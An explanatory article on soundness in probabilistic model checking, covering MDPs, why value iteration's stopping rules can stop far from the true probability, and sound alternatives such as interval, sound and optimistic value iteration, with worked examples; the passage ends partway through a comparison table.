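# Soundness of checkers in probabilistic verification and certificate validation

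## What a probabilistic model checker computes and what makes its answer sound

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a system is to do something of interest, given a mathematical model of its partly random behaviour. Typical questions are how often a protocol loses a message, or how likely a robot is ever to hit a person. The field dates from the 1980s, when researchers wanted to show that randomised algorithms work correctly. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes how its uses have widened since then. Engineers have used it to check two airbag designs against safety standards and to analyse pacemakers together with a probabilistic model of the heart. More recent work uses it to construct controllers for robots.

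A model checker calculates such figures from the model itself. Simulation can also estimate them from random runs, but it works poorly for rare events. *On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification*, by Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, points out that the number of runs needed becomes very large for a probability near 10⁻⁹. Simulation also has no direct way to handle choices with no assigned probabilities.

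### Models, policies and probabilities

The simplest model is a Markov chain. It has a finite set of states, and the probability of moving to each possible successor depends only on the current state. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choice. Each state has one or more actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the successors. The choice of action can represent a controller's decisions, an attacker's moves or the order in which parallel processes run.

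A three-state MDP adapted from *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates all the basic notions. In state s a vehicle is moving, in z it is safely parked, and in t it has collided. There are two actions in s. "Brake" leads to z, s and t with probability 1/3 each, and "coast" leads to t with certainty. States z and t each have only one action, which leads back to the same state.

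A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and fixing it turns the MDP into a Markov chain. The reachability probability is the probability of ever reaching a set of target states, here just t. If the policy always brakes, the probability p of a collision from s satisfies

p = 1/3 · 0 + 1/3 · p + 1/3 · 1,

which gives p = 1/2. If it always coasts, p = 1. A policy may also take the past into account: braking once and coasting afterwards gives 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. Such policies never beat the simple ones at this task. Chatterjee and colleagues note that policies which look only at the present state suffice for the best and the worst value, so in the example the minimum is 1/2 and the maximum is 1. If a controller makes the choice, the minimum is the best it can achieve. If nobody knows how the choice will fall, the maximum is the figure to worry about.

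Models can also assign rewards (or costs) to states, which are numbers that add up along a run until it reaches a target. If s has a reward of 1 for each second of motion, and both z and t count as targets, the expected reward is the average time until the vehicle comes to rest. Under braking, this expected reward e satisfies e = 1 + e/3, so e = 3/2, and under coasting it is 1. The usual convention gives infinite reward to runs that never reach a target. If t were the only target, braking would therefore have an infinite expected reward, because half of its runs end in z.

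### The Bellman operator and its least fixed point

Trying every policy is hopeless for a large model, since two actions in each of n states already make 2ⁿ policies. Model checkers work with an equation instead. Let x be a list that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every state, and write P(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The Bellman operator B turns x into a new list:

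B(x)(s) = 1, if s is a target state;

B(x)(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′), otherwise, where the sum runs over all successors s′.

Each state's value is the average of its successors' values under the action that makes this average smallest. For maximum probabilities, it is the largest average instead. For expected rewards, target states have value 0, and every other state's value is its own reward plus the smallest or largest average.

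A list that B leaves unchanged is a fixed point. The true probabilities are a fixed point, because the chance of a collision from a state must equal the average chance one step later under the best action, but there can be others. In the example, the equation for z is x(z) = x(z), which any number c satisfies. The equation for s then gives x(s) = (1 + c)/2. Setting c = 0 gives the true values for z, s and t, which are 0, 1/2 and 1. Setting c = 1 gives 1 for all three, which wrongly makes a collision certain for the vehicle safely parked in z.

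The reachability probabilities are the least fixed point of B, the one that is smallest in every state. Applying B repeatedly to a list of zeros shows why. The first update puts 1 at the targets, and after n further updates each state's value is the minimum probability of reaching a target within n steps. These values increase towards the reachability probabilities as n grows. If y is any fixed point, the initial zeros are at most y in every state. B is monotone, meaning that raising its inputs never lowers its outputs, so every later list is also at most y, and so is the limit.

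A list is inductive if one update does not increase any of its values, and co-inductive if one update does not decrease any of them. By the Knaster-Tarski theorem, every inductive list lies on or above the least fixed point, so it gives a valid upper bound. A co-inductive list is not always a valid lower bound. For example, the list of all ones is co-inductive but can lie above the least fixed point.

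### Value iteration and the tools that use it

Value iteration applies B repeatedly, usually starting from zeros, until it meets a stopping rule. In the example, the value of s runs through 0, 0, 1/3, 4/9, 13/27, … From the second entry on, each update divides the distance to 1/2 by three, but the value never reaches 1/2, so the tool needs a rule for when to stop. PRISM, one of the main tools, stops by default once no value changes by more than a relative 10⁻⁶ between updates, according to the manual page *Solution methods and options*. The best-known fault of the method is that a small change does not prove that the true value is near.

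The other two relevant tools are Storm, an open-source model checker with a Python interface, and mcsta, part of the Modest Toolset. *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) lists all three among the most prominent in the field. Users normally write a short description of the system using variables and rules, and the tool expands it into an explicit model that lists every state and transition. The tutorial *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) does this for Orchard, a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The rules fit on a page or two and expand into 22,469 states. Storm computes the highest achievable probability of winning as 0.6314. When Volk and colleagues loosened the precision setting from the default 10⁻⁶ to 0.1, Storm returned 0.5815 for the same query.

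### What soundness means

A tool is sound if every bound or verdict it reports is true of the model it was given. For reachability, let P(s) be the true probability from state s. Soundness then requires that the reported lower bound l and upper bound u satisfy

l(s) ≤ P(s) ≤ u(s)

for every state s of every MDP that the tool accepts. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, used essentially this condition as the specification of a solver that they proved correct in Isabelle/HOL. Isabelle/HOL is a proof assistant, a program in which people write proofs and a small core, the kernel, checks every step.

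Sound bounds can still be too imprecise, meaning too far apart, to be useful. For example, a program that always answers "between 0 and 1" is sound. If a rule allows a collision probability of at most 0.55, bounds of 0.4 and 0.6 don't show whether a system complies, while bounds of 0.49 and 0.51 show that it does. For the solver of Kohlen and colleagues, there is a proof that the bounds are valid after any number of updates. The evidence that they also come close together is from tests on 49 benchmark instances, where the gap always fell below 10⁻⁶.

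Completeness is a separate property, which means that a checker always returns an answer. PRISM aborts with an error if its values have not settled after 10,000 updates, and any tool can run out of memory. In both cases the user gets no answer rather than a false one.

"Correct" can mean several things, so Budde and colleagues set up separate tracks for different strengths of guarantee in their 2020 competition. The strictest track required the exact fraction, and only Storm entered it. Another required a relative error of at most 10⁻⁶ in every case. Weaker tracks allowed a tool to be wrong one time in twenty, or to use plain value iteration, in which case it only had to be right often.

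None of these guarantees covers fidelity, which is whether the MDP describes the real system. Soundness relates an answer only to the model, so the model has to be justified by other means. For example, the Orchard model assumes a fair die, with probability 1/6 for each face. Volk and colleagues let each probability vary by up to 1/36 in either direction and used Storm to compute the extremes. The best achievable chance of winning ranged from 0.4315 to 0.7961. With a range that wide, the sixth decimal place of 0.6314 doesn't matter, even if the tool that computed it is sound.

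### Where errors come from

Chatterjee and colleagues name four sources of error inside the tools, including ordinary programming bugs. For example, Kohlen and colleagues report that a bug in mcsta made its routine for expected rewards diverge on some inputs.

Unsound algorithms are a different problem, because they can give wrong answers even when implemented correctly. The main example is value iteration with its usual stopping rule, but optimisations and heuristics can also make a sound method unsound. A published proof doesn't always prevent this. Kohlen and colleagues found an omission in the printed pseudocode of an algorithm designed to repair value iteration. The omission showed up on only 1 of the 78 models in the standard benchmark collection, so a test suite could easily have missed it.

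Floating-point arithmetic, the fast, fixed-length arithmetic of ordinary processors, also introduces errors. It cannot store 1/3 exactly, and the nearest number in the usual 64-bit format is slightly too small. A program that loads the vehicle example therefore works on a slightly different MDP from the start, and every later operation may round again.

The last source of error is software that the tool's developers did not write. A model checker may rely on a commercial solver for linear programs (optimisation problems with linear constraints), and it then inherits the solver's errors.

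### From a system to a verdict

Developers can deal with these errors in two broad ways. They can prove the solver correct, as Kohlen and colleagues did, or they can leave the solver unverified and check each answer it produces. The second way needs a certificate, which is data delivered with an answer that lets a simpler program, called the checker, confirm the answer without repeating the search for it.

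The full chain begins with a system, or a policy that will control one. Someone turns it into a formal model and states the property it should have. A generator then searches for an answer and a certificate. The generator may be a conventional model checker or an AI system, such as a neural network trained for the task or a language model that writes the certificate. The checker reads the model, the property and the certificate, then accepts or rejects.

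Take the claim that the best policy in the vehicle example keeps the collision probability from s at or below 1/2. The certificate can be the list 0, 1/2, 1 for the states z, s and t. For s the checker computes

min {1/3 · 0 + 1/3 · 1/2 + 1/3 · 1, 1} = 1/2

and sees that the value has not gone up. The same holds for z and t, so the list is inductive and the claim is true. Value iteration would have needed infinitely many updates to reach 1/2 exactly. The checker needs one, and it makes no difference to the check whether the list came from Storm, from a neural network or from a lucky guess.

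The trusted base is everything that must be right for an accepted answer to be true. It excludes the generator because, as long as the checker is sound, a buggy generator, or even one built to deceive, can at worst produce certificates that the checker rejects. The checker itself is part of the trusted base, as are the model, the statement of the property, and some less conspicuous software. For example, Chatterjee and colleagues proved their checker correct in Isabelle/HOL, but not the programs that build the MDP from its high-level description or read it from a file. A mistake in those programs would leave a correct checker examining the wrong model.

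### Why a wrong "safe" is worse than no verdict

When a tool returns no answer, its users know they haven't established that the system is safe, and they can fall back on testing, add a safeguard or keep the system switched off. A wrong "safe" removes the reason to do any of this, and it looks the same as a correct one. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe how technical standards set acceptable failure probabilities for safety-critical equipment. If a checker computes a failure probability that is too low, a design that violates the standard can pass.

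The yearly competition for tools that verify ordinary C and Java programs penalises wrong answers more heavily than missing ones. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) gives the scoring rules. A correct proof that a program satisfies its specification earns 2 points, a wrong proof loses 32, a false alarm loses 16, and no answer scores 0. A tool therefore gains on average by answering "correct" only if it is right more than 16 times out of 17, or about 94% of the time. These weights are a convention of the competition, and 94% would be far too low for a pacemaker. In many categories, the organisers award points for a correct proof only after a separate program has confirmed the evidence that came with it.

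The same asymmetry applies to a certificate checker. If it rejects a good certificate, the generator has to try again, but if it accepts a bad one, a false statement about the system is treated as proved.

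## Why value iteration can stop far from the true probability

Value iteration usually stops once no state's value has changed by more than a small threshold ε since the previous iteration. Tools measure this change either in absolute terms or relative to the value itself. In the relative version, ε = 10⁻⁶ means one part in a million.

Both versions limit the last change, but the user cares about the remaining error, which is the distance from the final value to the true one. The last change can be small because the values are almost correct, or because they are changing slowly and are still far from the true ones.

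### A chain that mostly stays put

A three-state Markov chain shows how large the difference can be. From state s, the chain stays in s with probability 1−δ and moves to the target or a dead end with probability δ/2 each. The two exits are equally likely, so the true probability of reaching the target is 1/2, however small δ is.

Let x_k be the value of s after k updates, with x_0 = 0. The target has value 1 and the dead end has value 0 throughout. Each update computes

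x_k = (1−δ) · x_{k−1} + δ/2.

Subtracting both sides from 1/2 gives

1/2 − x_k = (1−δ) · (1/2 − x_{k−1}),

so every update multiplies the error by 1−δ. The error starts at 1/2, and therefore

x_k = ½ (1 − (1−δ)^k), with error ½ (1−δ)^k.

The last change is x_k − x_{k−1} = ½ δ (1−δ)^{k−1}. Dividing the error by it gives

error = last change × (1−δ)/δ.

The braking vehicle from the previous section is this chain with δ = 2/3. The remaining error is then always half the last change, so the rule is safe. With δ = 0.01 the remaining error is 99 times the last change, and with δ = 10⁻⁶ it is 999,999 times the last change.

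Now let δ and ε both be 10⁻⁶. The first update moves x from 0 to 0.0000005. This change is smaller than ε, so the absolute rule stops the iteration there. If the target is a collision, the tool reports a collision probability of one in two million when the true probability is one half.

The relative rule lets the iteration run longer, because the first change is as large as the new value. After k updates, the ratio of the last change to the value is about δ(1−δ)^k / (1 − (1−δ)^k). This ratio falls to ε when (1−δ)^k is about ε/(δ+ε), so the final value is near ½ · δ/(δ+ε). For δ = ε, the tool stops after ln 2/δ, or about 693,000, updates with a value of about 0.25, which is half the true value.

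The table gives the final values and approximate numbers of updates for ε = 10⁻⁶. The true value is 0.5 in every row.

| δ | Absolute rule: final value | Updates | Relative rule: final value | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.4999 | 850 | 0.49995 | 920 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.499 | 6,200 | 0.4995 | 6,900 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.49 | 39,000 | 0.495 | 46,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.40 | 161,000 | 0.455 | 240,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0000005 | 1 | 0.25 | 693,000 |

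The value x_k is the probability of reaching the target within k steps. After k steps, a fraction (1−δ)^k of runs is still in s, and half of those will reach the target later. The stopping rule does not account for these runs, but interval iteration does so by bounding the probability from both sides.

Since the values rise from zero, any error is an underestimate, leaving rounding aside. Underestimating the probability of completing a mission is pessimistic, but underestimating the probability of a collision is dangerous because it makes the system look safer than it is.

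The last change does give a safe stopping rule when future rewards are discounted. Planning problems often do this, multiplying rewards by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. Each update then shrinks the error by at least the factor γ, so the error is at most the last change times γ/(1−γ). *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2017) points out that model checkers usually can't use this rule, since discounting makes little sense for a reachability probability. In the slow chain, 1−δ takes the place of γ, but in a large model nobody knows the corresponding number in advance.

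### Fair coins are enough

A tool can avoid the slow convergence in the slow chain by solving x = (1−δ)x + δ/2 directly, which gives x = 1/2. PRISM offers a variant of value iteration that removes self-loops this way, but the method doesn't help when a loop passes through several states.

*Reachability in MDPs* (Haddad and Monmege, 2014) gives an example of this kind with no small transition probabilities. Its states form a row numbered from 0 to 2n. State 0 is the target, state 2n is a dead end, and the chain starts at state n. From there it moves one place left or right with probability 1/2 each. From any other state between the ends, it moves one place further out with probability 1/2 and returns to the start with probability 1/2. By symmetry, the true probability of reaching the target is 1/2, but after leaving the start the chain must move outward n − 1 times in a row to reach either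 end, which is unlikely when n is large.

The first update gives state 1 the value 1/2, the second gives state 2 the value 1/4, and the n-th gives the start state the value 1/2ⁿ. The largest change in update k is 1/2ᵏ, so the absolute rule stops the iteration once 1/2ᵏ is at most ε. Haddad and Monmege ran PRISM with n = 10 and ε = 10⁻³. It returned 0.000977 under the absolute rule and 0.198 under the relative rule, and both times it reported convergence without a warning. Interval iteration needed 10,548 updates to bound the true probability between 0.4995 and 0.5005.

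Haddad and Monmege's 2014 paper credits a 2011 tutorial by Forejt, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker with observing that these stopping rules do not guarantee an accurate result. The paper adds a concrete example of the failure and a remedy.

Baier and colleagues then tested three model checkers, PRISM, MRMC and IscasMC, on an example from the 2014 paper, and all three failed. On an MDP with 41 states and a true value of 0.5, MRMC returned 0 and PRISM returned about 0.1943.

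The slow chain explains the second figure. Haddad and Monmege's chain has 41 states when n = 20. Each attempt to get from the start to one of the ends takes about three steps on average and succeeds with probability 1/2¹⁹, so the chain behaves roughly like the slow chain with δ = 1/(3 · 2¹⁹), or about 6.4 × 10⁻⁷. For ε = 10⁻⁶, the formula ½ · δ/(δ+ε) gives 0.194.

Value iteration has the same problem with expected rewards. Baier and colleagues adapted the example so that the true expected reward is 1 from every state except the final one. With ε = 1/2ⁿ, value iteration stops after n updates, when its value for each of those states is still more than 3/8 too low.

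Instead of comparing successive values, one could fix a safe number of updates beforehand. Haddad and Monmege proved a bound that makes this possible once preprocessing has removed troublesome loops from the MDP. Let η be the smallest positive probability in the model, and let I be a number of steps within which every state can reach an end, whatever the policy. After m · I updates, the error is at most (1−η^I)^m. For the 41-state chain, η is 1/2 and I is 20, so guaranteeing an error of at most 10⁻⁶ with this bound takes about 290 million updates, whereas about 21 million would be enough by the slow-chain estimate. The bound is valid but loose, and it gets looser quickly as I grows.

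### How often ordinary models go wrong

*Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) reports that on most case studies value iteration converges fast enough for the result to meet the requested ε, so defenders of the customary rule can object that these examples are contrived. But the paper also states that ε has "no formal relation whatsoever" to the final error.

Baier and colleagues tested the stopping rule on 294 combinations of model and property from the standard PRISM benchmarks, with ε = 10⁻⁶. They compared the results with exact values or, where those were unavailable, with interval iteration. Under the absolute rule, 67 results (23%) were off by more than 10⁻⁶, but only two were off by more than 10⁻³, and none by more than 10⁻². The worst case was the expected number of steps in a randomised consensus protocol. The exact value is 3267, and PRISM computed 3266.9987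 under the absolute rule and 3262.69 under the relative rule. The latter is an error of 0.13%, which would lead few engineers to change a design.

The same researchers found a much worse case in separate work, using a simplified model of an error handler that was not designed to make value iteration fail. Value iteration gave a probability of 0.3286 and interval iteration gave 0.6871, again with ε = 10⁻⁶. If a requirement had set the limit at 0.5, whether the system passed would have depended on the method used.

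Competitions between the tools have produced similar findings. In *The 2019 Comparison of Tools for the Analysis of Quantitative Formal Models*, Hahn, Hartmanns and colleagues report on the first, QComp, which used 100 benchmark instances and accepted a relative error of 10⁻³. They consider the results of the customary stopping rule good enough for many practical models but possibly far off for others. On Haddad and Monmege's chain, ePMC (the successor of IscasMC), mcsta and Storm all returned wrong results in their default settings. PRISM reached its limit on the number of updates and reported an error.

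Budde and colleagues compared sound and unsound methods on the same instances in the 2020 edition. In the track that required a relative error of at most 10⁻⁶, the tools used sound methods, and the only wrong result came from a version of Storm that did not choose its settings automatically. The track that allowed plain value iteration produced more wrong results, although it tolerated errors a thousand times larger. These counts may be too low, because some instances had no reference value. The next edition, described in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), turned to more advanced kinds of problem.

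Hartmanns and Kaminski's experiments covered 94 instances, excluding those that every method solved within a second. Value iteration was occasionally wrong, more often for expected rewards than for probabilities. The sound methods agreed with every available reference value. On many of the instances that value iteration got wrong, their sound method needed much more time. This is consistent with the slow chain, where the stopping rule fails because convergence is slow.

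### Why a good record does not settle the matter

The defence is correct that the rule does little or no harm on most of the benchmarks, and a user who only wants a rough estimate may reasonably accept it. But a user with a new model needs to know whether it is one of the exceptions, and can't tell from the output or the model's size. The rule fails on the 41-state chain, while many models with millions of states converge quickly.

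Budde and colleagues explain that the correct answers in the competition were public, so each developer could have picked the loosest threshold that still gave an acceptable result on each benchmark. To prevent this, the participants agreed that everyone would use 10⁻⁶. They noted that users could not tune a tool this way because they don't know the true value for their own model.

Repeating the run with a smaller ε to see whether the answer changes can give false confidence in a wrong answer. On the 41-state chain, the absolute rule stops after 10 updates for ε = 10⁻³, after 14 for 10⁻⁴ and after 17 for 10⁻⁵. By then, no probability has reached the start state, so all three runs return exactly 0.

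Value iteration can return a wrong answer even if it runs until the values stop changing. In the 2020 competition, mcsta ran it this way in the track that required results correct to about 14 digits, and 9 of its answers were wrong. According to Budde and colleagues, it stopped in several cases only because of rounding.

### What the tools do by default

For MDPs, PRISM uses value iteration by default, with the relative 10⁻⁶ stopping rule mentioned earlier. Its current manual lists interval iteration as an option. For Markov chains, PRISM uses iterative methods for linear equations, with the same stopping rule.

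PRISM's limit of 10,000 updates gives some accidental protection. If a user enters the slow chain as an MDP with one action per state and sets δ = 10⁻⁶, PRISM reaches the limit long before update 693,000 and reports an error. The relative rule can stop within the limit only if δ is at least about 0.00065, and the final value is then within 0.001 of the true probability. This calculation holds only for the slow chain, and users can raise the limit. Baier and colleagues presumably did so, because by the same formulas PRISM would need about 770,000 updates to reach 0.1943.

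Storm also uses a form of value iteration by default, according to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*. The source code of Storm 1.11.1.1 has a setting that switches between relative and absolute error. The Storm website suggests a stricter precision for users with numerical problems. On a slowly converging model, a stricter precision reduces the error but doesn't show how much remains.

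In 2019, Hahn and colleagues listed plain value iteration as mcsta's default. A 2020 competition log of mcsta shows an explicit switch for optimistic value iteration, a sound variant that guesses an upper bound and tests it. Later versions may have a different default, so a user who needs a guarantee should select a sound method by name.

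## Bounding the probability from both sides

Plain value iteration approaches the true probability only from below, so it gives no limit on the remaining error. With an upper bound as well, the true probability lies between the two bounds, and the error is at most the distance between them. Interval iteration, sound value iteration and optimistic value iteration each obtain upper bounds differently.

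The slow chain from the previous section stays in s with probability 1−δ and has a true value of 1/2, which makes it a good test for all of them. The calculations below assume exact arithmetic.

### Interval iteration

Interval iteration runs value iteration twice in parallel. The lower sequence x starts at 0 in every state except the target. The upper sequence y starts at 1 in every state except the dead ends, which a search of the model's graph has already found and set to 0. Each update applies the Bellman operator to both sequences. The operator is monotone and leaves the true probabilities unchanged, so values that start above them stay above them. The algorithm stops once y and x differ by at most ε in every state.

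On the slow chain, the upper value follows the same rule as the lower one, y_k = (1−δ) · y_{k−1} + δ/2, but starts at 1. This gives

x_k = ½ (1 − (1−δ)^k) and y_k = ½ (1 + (1−δ)^k), with gap (1−δ)^k.

For δ = ε = 10⁻⁶, the gap falls to ε after about 13.8 million updates. The relative stopping rule ended the iteration after about 693,000 updates and returned 0.25. At that point, interval iteration has bounds of 0.25 and 0.75 and continues because they are more than ε apart.

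Haddad and Monmege (2016) show in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* that, on a Markov chain, x_k is the probability of reaching the target within k steps and y_k is the probability of avoiding the dead end for k steps. The gap between them is the probability that the run is still undecided after k steps. If a user needs the value of only one state, the iteration can stop as soon as the gap is small there, which can save a lot of work. In one of their chains, the starting state needs n − 1 updates, while another state needs a number that grows with n².

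### Why the upper values can stick

In some models the upper values never converge to the true ones. Suppose two states a and b form a loop. The only action in a leads to b. In b, the action "return" leads back to a, and the action "leave" leads to the target or the dead end with probability 1/2 each. The maximum probability of reaching the target is 1/2 from both states, since going around the loop before leaving does not increase it.

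The upper sequence starts at 1 in both states, and one update computes

a: value of b = 1;

b: max {value of a, 1/2} = max {1, 1/2} = 1.

The values have not changed, so later iterations will not change them either. Any number between 1/2 and 1, assigned to both states, is also a fixed point. For maximum probabilities, y_k is the highest probability with which a policy can avoid the dead end for k steps, and a policy that circles forever always avoids it.

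States a and b form an end component, a set of states with chosen actions in which a policy can stay forever and still visit every state in the set. End components also cause problems for minimum probabilities. In the example, the true minimum is 0 because a policy that keeps circling never reaches the target, but the upper sequence drops from 1 to 1/2 in both states and stays there.

Haddad and Monmege remove the end components before the iteration starts, and the method depends on the question:

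- For minimum probabilities, they merge every end component other than the target into a single dead end with value 0, since a policy can choose to stay in it.
- For maximum probabilities, they replace each end component by a single state that keeps only the actions with some chance of leaving. A component that no action can leave becomes part of the dead end.

All states of an end component have the same maximum probability, because a policy can get from any of them to any other with probability 1. Merging them therefore doesn't change the maximum probabilities. In the example, the merged state has only the action "leave", and the first update lowers its upper value from 1 to 1/2.

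An algorithm can find the largest end components in polynomial time. It starts with all states and deletes every action that might lead out of the current set. Then it splits what remains into parts whose states can all reach each other, and repeats this on each part until nothing changes. Merging each component into a single state leaves the Bellman operator with only one fixed point, so the lower and upper sequences both converge to the true probabilities.

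Model checkers usually do simpler preprocessing that finds only the states whose probability is exactly 0 or 1. According to Haddad and Monmege, this is enough for minimum probabilities but not for maximum ones. In the example, it would leave a and b unchanged because their value is 1/2. Haddad and Monmege also note that a published theorem is wrong about this.

### How many updates interval iteration needs

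The convergence bound from the previous section comes from sorting the states into levels. The target and the dead end form level 0. A state belongs to the next level if every one of its actions has some chance of moving to a lower level. Once the end components are gone, every state has a level. The number I in the bound is the highest level. Whatever the policy does, a run reaches level 0 within I steps with probability at least η^I, where η is again the smallest positive transition probability. Interval iteration therefore stops after at most

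I · ⌈log ε / log(1−η^I)⌉

updates. On the slow chain, I is 1 and η is δ/2. For δ = ε = 10⁻⁶ the bound is about 27.6 million updates, twice the true number, because η accounts for only one of the two exits. On Haddad and Monmege's chain with fair coins and n = 10, the bound for ε = 10⁻³ is 70,710 updates, and the actual number was 10,548.

If the transition probabilities are fractions, a narrow enough interval contains only one candidate for the true value, so interval iteration can in principle give exact answers. For N states and denominators of at most d, Haddad and Monmege prove that 8N³⌈(1/η)^N log₂ d⌉ updates are enough. For the three-state slow chain with δ = 10⁻⁶, that is about 3.6 × 10²² updates. The bound improves on an earlier one but is of no practical use here.

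Haddad and Monmege also extend the method to models whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within certain ranges, like the variant of the Orchard game with an uncertain die. One can rewrite such a model as an ordinary MDP, but the result may be exponentially larger. They show how to find and merge the end components without rewriting the model.

### Expected rewards need a computed starting bound

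A probability is never greater than 1, so 1 is always a safe starting value for the upper sequence. Expected rewards have no such general bound. If each step in s earns a reward of 1 and both exits of the slow chain count as targets, the expected reward is 1/δ. For δ = 10⁻⁶ this is a million, so any smaller starting value is not an upper bound.

Baier and colleagues therefore compute a ceiling from the model's graph before the iteration starts. They assume that every policy reaches a target with certainty. The expected reward is then the sum, over all states, of the expected number of visits to a state times the reward earned there. For a fixed policy, the expected number of visits to a state t is

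(probability of ever reaching t) / (1 − probability of returning to t).

The numerator is at most 1, so an upper bound on the probability of returning is enough. The simplest bound uses the group of states that can reach t and that t can reach. Let c be the size of this group, p the smallest positive probability of a move within it, and e the smallest positive probability with which any action leaves it. The probability of returning to t is at most 1 − p^(c−1) · e, so the expected number of visits is at most 1/(p^(c−1) · e). On the slow chain, c is 1 and e is δ, so the bound on expected visits is 1/δ, which is exact.

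For large groups, the formula gives enormous numbers. With 100 states and p = 0.1, the factor p^(c−1) alone is 10⁻⁹⁹. On about half of the benchmark instances, the ceiling was too large for a 64-bit floating-point number, whose maximum is about 10³⁰⁸. A second version works outwards from the targets level by level and usually gives much smaller ceilings, but these can still exceed the true value by many orders of magnitude.

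A ceiling that starts too high adds fewer updates than one might expect. On the slow chain, each update shrinks the gap by the same factor, so a ceiling ten times higher adds a fixed number of updates, about 2.3 million for δ = 10⁻⁶. In Baier and colleagues' tests, the number of updates also grew far less than the ceilings did. The increase was modest on most models, though in the most extreme case the number rose from 5 with plain value iteration to 159 with interval iteration. For the randomised consensus protocol, where value iteration had returned 3266.9987 instead of 3267, interval iteration returned 3267.0000005.

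A valid upper bound can also rise before it falls. In an example by Baier and colleagues, state 1 offers a choice between collecting 6 and moving to state 2, or collecting 1 and finishing. State 2 leads back to state 1 or to the finish with probability 1/2 each. The maximum expected rewards are 12 and 6. If the upper sequence starts at 14 and 10, one update gives

state 1: max {6 + 10, 1} = 16;

state 2: ½ · 14 + ½ · 0 = 7.

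The value of state 1 has gone up although 14 was already a correct bound. Baier and colleagues solve this by keeping the smaller of the old and the new value in each state, so the upper values never increase.

### Sound value iteration

*Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) computes two numbers for every undecided state, one that is neither a target nor a dead end. From that state, reach_k is the probability of reaching the target within k steps, and stay_k is the probability of still being undecided after k steps. The true probability of reaching the target is reach_k plus the probability of still being undecided after k steps and reaching the target later.

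To limit this later contribution, let h be the highest true probability among the undecided states, and consider the state that has it. A run from there that is still undecided after k steps is in some undecided state, from which its chance of success is at most h. Hence

h ≤ reach_k + stay_k · h, and so h ≤ reach_k / (1 − stay_k).

The algorithm doesn't know which state has the highest probability, so it computes this ratio for all undecided states and takes the largest as an upper bound u. By the same argument, the smallest ratio is a lower bound l. For every undecided state,

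reach_k + stay_k · l ≤ true probability ≤ reach_k + stay_k · u.

The ratios exist only once stay_k is below 1 in every undecided state, which may take several updates.

On the slow chain, one update gives reach_1 = δ/2 and stay_1 = 1−δ. The only ratio is (δ/2)/δ = 1/2, so l and u are both 1/2 and the algorithm stops with the exact answer, however small δ is. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Azeem, Kretinsky and Weininger, 2025) uses the same chain with δ = 0.02 and a precision of 10⁻⁶. With these values, interval iteration needs 682 updates and sound value iteration needs one.

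The gain is this large because the slow chain has a single undecided state. But on Haddad and Monmege's chain with fair coins, the state next to the target has a true probability of 3/4 and the state next to the dead end has 1/4. So u must be at least 3/4 and l at most 1/4, which keeps the gap at the start state to at least half the undecided probability. For ε = 10⁻³, sound value iteration therefore saves at most about a tenth of the updates that interval iteration makes.

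In an MDP, the best action can depend on the current value of u. Quatmann and Katoen give an example in which the starting state has two actions. Action α never reaches the target in one step but leaves the run undecided with probability 0.8. Action β reaches the target with probability 0.3 and leaves the run undecided with probability 0.4. With u = 1, α looks better:

α: 0 + 0.8 · 1 = 0.8;

β: 0.3 + 0.4 · 1 = 0.7.

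After two updates with α, the ratio for this state is 0.08/(1 − 0.72), or about 0.29, and the ratios of the other states are lower. But always choosing β gives a probability of 0.3/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5, so 0.29 is not a valid upper bound. The error comes from still using the figures for α after u has fallen so low that β is the better choice. The two actions are equally good when 0.8u = 0.3 + 0.4u, which gives u = 0.75. The algorithm computes this threshold, called the decision value, and never lowers u below the highest decision value found so far. The bounds still converge because stay_k falls towards 0.

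Sound value iteration also works for expected rewards, with the reward collected in k steps in place of reach_k. The ratios then provide the upper bound, so it need not be computed beforehand. On the slow chain with a reward of 1 per step, the first update gives the exact value, 1/(1 − (1−δ)) = 1/δ. The algorithm still requires removing end components, because stay_k would remain 1 in a loop that a policy never has to leave.

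### Optimistic value iteration

Hartmanns and Kaminski start from the observation that plain value iteration is usually close to the true value when it stops, but can't prove it. Their optimistic value iteration adds the proof in four steps:

1. Run value iteration until its usual stopping rule applies. The result v is a lower bound.
2. Guess an upper bound u, by adding ε to every undecided state's value or by multiplying these values by 1+ε.
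3. Apply the Bellman operator to u. If no value goes up, u is inductive and therefore a valid upper bound.
4. If every value goes up, or u falls below v somewhere, reject the guess, tighten the stopping rule and return to step 1. If some values go up and others go down, keep updating both lists until the matter is settled.

On the slow chain with δ = ε = 10⁻⁶, the absolute stopping rule applies after one update, with v = 0.0000005. The guess is u = 0.0000015, and the test computes

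(1−δ) · 0.0000015 + δ/2 ≈ 0.0000020.

The value has gone up, so the algorithm rejects the guess. In general, one update changes u by δ · (1/2 − u), so on this chain the test accepts a guess exactly when it is at least 1/2, the true value.

After each rejection, Hartmanns and Kaminski's implementation sets the new threshold to half the last change. On the slow chain, reaching each new threshold takes about 693,000 more updates and halves the remaining error. The next guesses are just above 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375, and the test rejects all of them. It accepts the twentieth guess, after about 13.2 million updates. This total is close to that of interval iteration, but almost all of the updates involve one list instead of two, so the method needs about half as much arithmetic.

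The table compares the methods on the slow chain for δ = ε = 10⁻⁶.

| Method | Updates | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, absolute rule | 1 | 0.0000005, wrong |
| Value iteration, relative rule | 693,000 | 0.25, wrong |
| Interval iteration | 13.8 million, on two lists | Bounds 10⁻⁶ apart |
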